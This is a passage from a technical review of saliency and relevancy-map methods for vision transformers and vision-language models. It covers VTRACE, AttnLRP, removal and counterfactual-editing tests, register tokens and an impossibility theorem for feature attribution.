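Saliency-R1 identifies the most important few percent of the pixels better than AttnLRP on all three datasets. At 30% of the pixels, AttnLRP does better in three of the six comparisons, so its advantage is among the lower-ranked pixels. Rollout does worse than Saliency-R1 in every comparison. At 30%, raw attention does even worse than Rollout, with a deletion score of 73.5 on COCO Caption.

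The insertion results at 5% are near or below zero. Adding a few patches to a blank canvas evidently gives the model no more information than the canvas alone, and sometimes makes the original response less likely. The comparison has no random-order control.

### Tracing relevance through the reasoning

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, argue that counting only direct contributions misses much of the image's influence when a model writes out its reasoning. In one example they selected, the relevant evidence is a police officer's cap. The cap ranks 164th of 176 image patches if the method counts only direct contributions, 51st if it follows the single strongest path through the reasoning, and 2nd if it adds up all the paths.

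The VTRACE method first computes a score $W_{ij}$ for what each token $i$ passes directly to each later token $j$. In every layer, it takes the content that token $i$ contributes through the attention heads, subtracts the average for all tokens of the same kind (image or text), and measures how well the remainder agrees with the total change in token $j$. The subtraction removes whatever all visual tokens have in common. The method then sets negative results to zero and averages over the layers.

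The second step adds up all the paths. If $\hat{W}$ is the matrix $W$ divided by its largest entry, then $\hat{W}^2$ contains the paths with one stop on the way, $\hat{W}^3$ those with two, and so on:

$$R = \hat{W} + \hat{W}^2 + \hat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

The sum is finite because tokens pass information only to later tokens. Suppose a patch on the sign passes 0.1 directly to "stop" and 0.8 to "octagonal", which passes 0.9 to "stop". That patch's total contribution to "stop" is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. A patch of road that passes 0.3 directly to "stop" and has no other route has a total of 0.3, so it ranks below the sign patch, though it would rank above it if we counted only direct contributions.

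A token's score is its total contribution to the response, multiplied by one plus the total it received from earlier tokens. A path from one patch through another therefore adds to the scores of both. Visual tokens late in the sequence have more tokens before them, so this rule may give higher scores to patches near the bottom of the image.

The third step makes image and text scores comparable. Earlier methods tend to rank the question's words and answer options far above the image. Yuan and colleagues replace all visual tokens, all question tokens and then both with padding, and record the falls in log-probability, $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$. The image's share follows from its Shapley value:

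$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\right)$$

If the falls are 2, 3 and 6, the image's value is 2.5 and the text's is 3.5. VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by the same number so that they make up 2.5/6, or 42%, of the total, which leaves the order of the patches unchanged.

### Removal tests on six reasoning benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on Qwen3-VL-8B with six visual reasoning benchmarks, which include mathematics, college-level questions and puzzles. The model wrote its reasoning and answer once for each question, and they used every method to explain that same response. They blurred the selected parts of the image and reran the vision encoder each time. In the joint test, they ranked image and question tokens together and replaced the selected question tokens with padding.

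The measure is the likelihood of the original response, scaled from 0 for a completely altered input to 1 for the intact input. The values are averages over the six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. ReAGent replaces words or patches and records the change in the output.

| Method | Image only, deletion (lower is better) | Image only, insertion (higher is better) | Joint, deletion | Joint, insertion |
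|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.338 | 0.636 | 0.182 | 0.614 |
| AttnLRP | 0.376 | 0.585 | 0.240 | 0.549 |
| Rollout | 0.414 | 0.584 | 0.290 | 0.533 |
| ReAGent | 0.454 | 0.509 | 0.331 | 0.375 |

This comparison also lacks a random order, which should get about the same score on deletion and insertion. The gap between the two image-only scores is 0.055 for ReAGent, 0.170 for rollout, 0.208 for AttnLRP and 0.298 for VTRACE. Part of each gap is artificial, because Yuan and colleagues don't let the deletion curve rise again or the insertion curve fall.

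Rollout does better here than in the tests by Gong and colleagues. On images alone, it matches AttnLRP for insertion, although AttnLRP does better for deletion on all six benchmarks. The target score may explain Rollout's improvement. Rollout can't distinguish one word from another, but that matters less when a single map has to explain a response of several hundred words.

AttnLRP's scores also seem less well proportioned. A variant of the test called MAS penalises a map if the share of relevance restored differs from the share of the output recovered. Rollout beats AttnLRP on MAS insertion by 0.007 to 0.056 across MMStar, MathVista, MMMU and MMMU-Pro. AttnLRP is also resource-intensive for long responses because it needs a backward pass for every token. At around 3,000 tokens, it used 87 GB of memory, compared with 31 GB for VTRACE.

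When Yuan and colleagues left out the paths through other tokens, VTRACE's image-only insertion score fell from 0.631 to 0.578 and its joint score fell from 0.610 to 0.470. When they left out the adjustment between image and text, which gives the image a larger share, the joint score fell only to 0.602. Most of the improvement therefore comes from following the reasoning through those paths.

Gong and colleagues, by contrast, ignored indirect contributions because earlier work had found them minor. Both approaches may be right for their own tests, since indirect paths probably matter more in a long chain of reasoning than in a response to an image from a captioning dataset.

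### Map alignment as a training reward

Gong and colleagues developed their map in order to train models with it. They used 8,080 questions for which people had drawn a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. A response earns up to one point for a correct answer, one for the right format, and one for alignment:

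$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{relevance inside the box}}{\text{relevance in the whole image}}$$

After supervised fine-tuning and this training, the alignment of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new questions rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. This increase is not evidence that the model uses the boxed region more, because the training rewarded the same ratio. The model wrote all eight responses with the same weights, so their alignment scores differ only because their text differs. A model could raise its score by writing more words about the boxed object and fewer about the background, without changing how it arrives at the answer.

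Accuracy is a more independent measure. Across nine benchmarks, the model scored an average of 1.5 points higher than one trained the same way without the alignment reward. The difference was largest on SalBench, a test of spotting the odd one out, where the model scored 63.7% compared with 56.5%.

But these gains are weak evidence that the map is faithful. Gong and colleagues also trained a version with a reward based on plain attention, which had done badly in their removal tests. It still averaged about 0.7 points more than the version without an alignment reward, roughly half of the full gain.

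They ran the deletion and insertion tests only on an untrained 3B model, so those results don't carry over to the trained ones. A model rewarded for producing a certain kind of map may produce it for different reasons than before, so checking a trained model requires a test that does not use the rewarded map. Gong and colleagues ran one such test by adding noise to either the relevant part of the image or the background. They report that the trained model lost more accuracy than the base model from noise in the relevant part, and less from noise in the background. This is better evidence than the heatmaps, and a removal test using another method's maps would be too.

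Yuan and colleagues use relevance in training without rewarding the model for a particular distribution of relevance over the image, which puts less optimization pressure on the map. Their method, VTRACE, gives 1.5 times the usual training weight to the 40% of response tokens with the highest scores. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 65.27 on eight benchmarks with VTRACE, compared with 63.99 with ordinary training.

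### Editing the image

Blurring or blanking a region removes everything in it, whereas an image editor can change one property and leave the rest. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) use image editors in *EDCT-Bench* to test the explanations that models write. They ask a model a question and then ask it to explain its answer. A language model extracts the visual evidence that the explanation cites, and an image editor alters that evidence. After checking that the edit stayed mostly within the intended area, they ask the question again.

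In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, but the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. A relevancy map that highlighted the racket could not have revealed this error, because it doesn't show whether the model responded to the strings or to the outline.

The answer doesn't always have to change. If a model recognises a car by its headlights and tyres, removing the headlights leaves enough evidence to answer "car", but the new explanation must not mention the headlights. A second language model judges the result, and the first model passes only if its answer and explanation both fit the edited image.

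On 300 images with questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, six models had pass rates ranging from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's score varied from 0.53 to 0.61 depending on the judge and editor. Ding and colleagues point out that passing shows only that these edits revealed no inconsistency.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test with 5,307 pairs of images that differ by one object. For eight open models, it measures how much removing the object shifts the answer probabilities and checks whether the explanation mentions the object. The explanations often left out objects whose removal had a large effect and mentioned objects whose removal had a small effect. Explanations written after the answer matched the measured effects better than reasoning written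 before it.

The editor could have caused the shifts by altering the image in other ways. As a control, the researchers had it reproduce the images without removing anything, and the shifts were smaller. In a manual check of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 88%.

These pairs could also test relevancy maps. If a map is faithful, removing the objects it marks as most relevant should change the answer the most. The edited images look natural, so this test would reduce the problem of black or blurred patches, but the result would still depend on what the editor puts in the object's place.

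## What a relevancy map can and cannot tell about a decision

Relevancy maps can support conclusions about how a model works if researchers compare them with suitable alternatives, as two studies did, one on counting and one on misleading backgrounds.

### Comparing maps for right and wrong numbers

CLIP is poor at counting. For the caption "nine hearts", it retrieved an image with 11 hearts and a printed "9". *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) fine-tuned the model on images in which an object detector had confirmed the number of objects. Each image came with its true caption and a copy of that caption with a wrong number, such as "six dogs" for a photograph of three. Training raised the image's similarity to the true caption relative to the altered one.

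The team then tested the model on 540 other images. For each image, the model chose among nine captions that differed only in the number, from "two" to "ten", so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The original CLIP-B/32 chose correctly for 31.7% of the images and the fine-tuned model for 75.9%. A version fine-tuned only on general image-text pairs reached 32.9%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

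The team used the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues to compute maps and find out what had changed. The original model's maps mostly highlighted one of the objects, while the fine-tuned model's maps highlighted all of them. The number word in the caption also had more relevance in the fine-tuned model.

The team then checked whether fine-tuning had simply made the model respond to every object in every image. They paired one image containing five stars with captions giving each number from two to six, and compared the maps. With the correct number, the fine-tuned model's map concentrated on the stars, while the original model's map highlighted every type of object in the image.

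This comparison makes the interpretation credible because the image stays the same and only the number in the caption changes. The accuracy figures, which don't depend on the maps, also support it. However, the maps are selected examples, and the team didn't check them with a removal test. A map could also highlight all five stars if the model recognised a typical arrangement of five objects instead of counting them. The fine-tuned model makes mistakes when objects form a grid typical of another number, so the layout probably affects its answers. A further test would be to remove one star's tokens and check whether the caption with "four" then scores higher than the one with "five".

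### Checking a suspicion by discarding tokens

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (not the team that developed vStream) looked for photographs that a model classifies by something other than the object. They used token removal to build the map itself. They removed each of a ViT-B/16's 196 tokens on its own, reran the model, and recorded how far its confidence in the correct class fell. They then divided the largest fall for a token outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall for a token inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the box.

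The team compared three models with the same architecture but different training. One was trained on labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained without them. On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the label-trained model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. In some photographs, the most influential tokens lay on a watermark. In others, the label-trained model relied on the object's surroundings, while DINO and MAE relied on the object.

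Two controls support these readings. All three models had the same architecture and saw the same photographs, so the differences must come from training. The team also masked the 20 tokens ranked highest by their own maps and, separately, the 20 ranked highest by Grad-CAM. The label-trained model's confidence fell by 0.20 with their maps and by 0.11 with Grad-CAM. They didn't report results for masking tokens in random order in this comparison.

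A high ratio doesn't always indicate a misleading cue. ImageNet's box for one photograph of rapeseed covers only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as background. The measure is also biased upward for small objects. If the box covers 20 tokens, the ratio compares the largest of 176 values with the largest of 20, and random variation alone would tend to push it above 1. This may partly explain why the label-trained model's average was 0.88 for objects of up to 40 tokens but 0.51 for those of 121 to 160. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the measure against known cases of spurious correlation.

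The watermark examples are more convincing than the averages because a watermark is clearly not part of the object. But dropping a token removes both the watermark and the part of the image beneath it.

### Location and property

A map shows where the relevant patches are, but the reader has to infer which property of them the model used. If a map for "nine hearts" were bright only over the printed "9", the digit would be the obvious explanation. A map that was bright over the hearts would be harder to interpret, because the model could have responded to their colour, shape or number.

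Editing the image might show which property of an object mattered, which a removal test can't do. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign has a similarity of 0.30 to its caption, and removing the sign's patches lowers this to 0.20. If we recolour the sign blue, the similarity might be 0.29, and if we make the sign round, it might be 0.22. These invented results would suggest that the shape mattered more than the colour, but the map of the original photograph would be the same whichever property mattered.

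Comparing the maps for two captions that differ only in a number word also helps, because any difference between the maps must come from that word. The comparison still doesn't show how the model connects the word to the image.

### Patches that matter only together

A map has one score for each patch, so it can't show that two patches depend on each other. Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a ball, each in its own patch, and we look at the score for "playing fetch". Here are three possible models:

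| Visible patches | Model needs both | Either is enough | Contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ball only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Shapley value of each patch* | *0.5* | *0.5* | *0.5* |
| *Leave-one-out score of each patch* | *1* | *0* | *0.5* |

The models work differently but have identical Shapley maps. Leave-one-out scores distinguish them in this example, but a score of 1 for each patch could also come from a model that adds two separate contributions of 1.

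What separates the models is the interaction between the patches:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{dog}) - f(\text{ball}) + f(\text{neither})$$

The interaction between two patches is 1 if the model needs both, −1 if either is enough, and 0 if their contributions add up. An image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and larger groups can interact too, so a heatmap couldn't show every interaction.

The most-relevant-first test is sensitive to interactions between patches. In the first model, the score falls to 0 when we remove one patch. In the second, it falls to 0 only when we remove both, and in the third it falls in two equal steps. The score curve therefore contains information that the Shapley map lacks, but in a real photograph the curve doesn't identify which patches interact.

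Under the formula Kang and colleagues give, the effect of removing one token from a complete 196-token image makes up only 1/196 of the weight in that token's Shapley value. The rest of the weight goes to the token's effect when other tokens are also missing.

Pruning experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that such joint effects are large in practice. LLaVA-1.5 located objects much better with a mixture of object patches and area averages than with the object's patches alone. It was right 63.0% of the time with the mixture and 44.6% of the time with area averages alone. The value of detailed patches appears to depend on whether the model also receives an overview of the image.

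### Background tokens that hold information about the whole image

A token in a late layer may also no longer represent the patch at its position. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) describe bright spots in the attention maps of several models, often on plain background. They studied these spots mainly in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels.

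The tokens at these spots had unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2.4% of the tokens had a norm above 150, while most stayed below 100. The large-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and their patches closely resembled the neighbouring ones.

To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet's team trained simple linear models on single tokens. The models identified the patch's position in 41.7% of cases from an ordinary token, but in only 22.8% from a high-norm token. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. However, high-norm tokens were much better for recognising what the whole image showed. On a collection of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 79.1% with one high-norm token and 17.1% with an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the transformer reuses tokens from uninformative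 patches to store information about the whole image.

A bright patch of sky in a late-layer map can be misleading, because the model may be using the token at that position for information about the aircraft. A method that traces relevance back through every layer could, in principle, assign that relevance to the aircraft, whereas raw attention in the last layer assigns it to the sky.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments on more models. They used a single token to classify ImageNet photographs, choosing either an ordinary token or one from the 2% with the largest norms:

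| Model | Summary of the whole image | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 82.0% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 80.9% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The summary is the [CLS] token in the first four models and the average of all patch tokens in the last two. The original finding holds for DINOv2-G and for smaller models such as OpenCLIP-B, an open reproduction of CLIP. DINOv2-S has no clear outliers and hardly any difference. In PVT, which reduces the resolution of the token grid from stage to stage, the high-norm tokens are worse for classification.

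The column for ordinary tokens matters just as much for reading maps. One random ordinary token is enough to pick the correct class out of 1,000 at least half of the time. Some of these tokens lie on the object, but the figures suggest that many late tokens hold information from well beyond their own patch, so the problem affects ordinary tokens as well as the few bright spots.

A large norm isn't a reliable sign of global information either. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in transformers that generate images, the added tokens with the highest norms gave the lowest classification accuracy, about 2%, while some others reached about 90%. Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps that did not correspond to high-norm tokens, so filtering tokens by norm wouldn't remove every misleading spot.

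### Clean maps that miss the main source

Darcet's team proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input. The model can store information about the whole image there instead of in background patches. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps looked cleaner.

But a cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They let [CLS] attend only to the patches or only to the registers in the last layer, and compared each result with its normal output. In the two smallest models, the patches alone gave almost the same output. In the largest model, the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches alone did.

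For one photograph, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 to the layer's total attention output. The attention map over the patches looked clean, but it described a part of the output that was nearly orthogonal to the total. Lappe and Giese note that not all images show such a large separation. They also found a similar effect without registers, which occurs because the skip connection lets [CLS] carry information from earlier layers past the last attention step.

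These results are evidence against maps from the last layer alone. They are weaker evidence against methods that combine all layers, since those methods can include the route from a patch through a register to [CLS]. A patch-removal test on models with registers would be needed to check whether they follow that route correctly.

### Changing a map without changing the accuracy

Bright spots can also move without any change in how well the model performs. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in one MLP. They copied these neurons' highest activation to chosen positions and set their activations to zero elsewhere. This let them arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart, and the attention of [CLS] moved with the tokens.

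They then moved the activations to an extra token outside the image. The bright spots disappeared from the attention map, but accuracy on ImageNet without further training remained 71.3% for the smaller model and 76.4% for the larger ViT-L/14. When they instead set the neurons to zero everywhere, the smaller model's accuracy fell by about 20%. The model needs these activations, but their position in the image seems to matter little.

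Jiang and colleagues also moved the high-norm tokens onto parts of an image that contained an added, misleading word. This suppressed the content of those patches and improved the model's robustness to such attacks by 43%. The result is good evidence that a high-norm token loses its local content, because the team caused the change rather than only observing a correlation.

The experiment has limits as a demonstration of manipulated maps. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee the same prediction for every photograph, and the team reported accuracy for the extra token but not for the heart. The edit also changes the model's computation, so each attention map might correctly describe its own version of the model. The team changed attention maps, not gradient-weighted relevancy maps, which would change less if the gradients at the bright spots are small. The result still rules out treating the position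 of a bright spot as direct evidence about the pixels there.

### The impossibility theorem

Arora and colleagues cite a theorem to support training maps directly, but the theorem also raises a more general doubt. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user who sees only a feature's score can tell how the model would respond to a small change in that feature. For an image, they treated each pixel as a feature.

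The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. As a formula, completeness requires the scores $\phi_j$ for an image $x$ and a baseline $\mu$, such as a black image, to satisfy

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Linearity here means that if the model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

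There are two further assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks generally satisfy this.

An example with one pixel shows why the theorem holds. The pixel's brightness is 0.5, the baseline is black, or 0, and we want to know whether the output rises when the pixel becomes slightly brighter:

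| Model | Output between 0.4 and 0.6 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | Falls | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | Same as A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same score even though they respond in opposite ways, and A and C have different scores even though they respond identically to every small change. The score depends on the output for a black pixel, which may be unrelated to the model's behaviour near the actual photograph. The comparison of A and C also shows that someone could change a map at will without changing any prediction near a photograph.

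Bilodeau's team proved that this is possible for any score and any local behaviour. If a rule uses the score to decide between two kinds of model, its worst-case success rates for the two kinds add up to at most 1. A coin flip also achieves a total of 1, with 0.5 for each kind.

This is a statement about the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. The team therefore tested small networks on eight datasets, three of them image collections, on two questions users would want answered: whether brightening a pixel raises the output, and whether the output is sensitive to that pixel at all. On images, rules based on SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did little better than chance. But the experiment is weak evidence about 16×16 patches in a vision transformer, because it used convolutional networks and changed one pixel at a time, which usually has a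 tiny effect.

The theorem also doesn't cover every relevancy map. Gradient-weighted attention isn't complete, because its scores don't add up to the output. LRP aims for scores that add up to the output itself, with no baseline. The theorem also assumes that a model's input-output function determines its map, but You and colleagues showed that LRP can produce two different maps for the same function. The reliability of these methods needs separate evidence, since falling outside the theorem doesn't make them more trustworthy.

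Removal tests remain possible because they run the model again instead of inferring its behaviour from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can answer their questions. Suppose we want to detect whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when one feature changes by up to $\delta$, and the output's slope is never steeper than $L$. With $n$ runs at random values, the chance of detecting a change is at least

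$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and the test never reports a change that doesn't exist. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a chance of 92%. But for ten features together, the team calculates that about 20,000 runs are necessary to exceed 90%, because the number grows exponentially. Testing every combination of 196 patches this way is out of the question.

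A removal test along one ranking needs far fewer runs because it examines far fewer combinations of patches. It measures how the model responds when we remove patches in that order. It doesn't show how the model would respond if we removed other sets of patches or slightly changed a patch's brightness.

### Claims that a passed removal test supports

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a dog". The 49 highest-ranked patches all lie on the dog, and we run both removal tests, dropping tokens before the first layer and averaging the control over many random orders. The numbers are invented:

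| Patches that remain | Ranked by the map | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 49, after removing the least relevant first | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 147, after removing the most relevant first | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The first row supports the claim that the 49 patches on the dog are nearly enough to produce this similarity. The second row shows that removing them lowers the similarity much more than removing 49 random patches. The similarity therefore depended on at least some of these patches, unless the compact gap they left disturbed the model more than scattered gaps do.

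The result does not show that CLIP recognised the dog by its shape, or that each of the 49 patches mattered. The head alone might have been enough, or the model might have needed both the head and the paws. The result also does not show that a patch with twice the relevance had twice the effect.

The remaining 147 patches may also have contributed to the original similarity. If they include a lawn that would have supported the same caption, the model may have used both the dog and the lawn. Removing the lawn alone, the dog alone, and then both would test this.

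These claims apply to one photograph, one caption and one way of removing patches. If a method passes the patch-removal test on average over thousands of photographs, its map of a new photograph is more likely to rank the patches well, but some of its maps will still be wrong. For an important decision, running the test on the photograph itself is safer.

Passing both tests also doesn't show that the map helps people predict the model's errors, because removal tests don't involve people. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to ask two groups to predict the model's answers to new photographs, give the maps to only one group, and compare how often each group is right.
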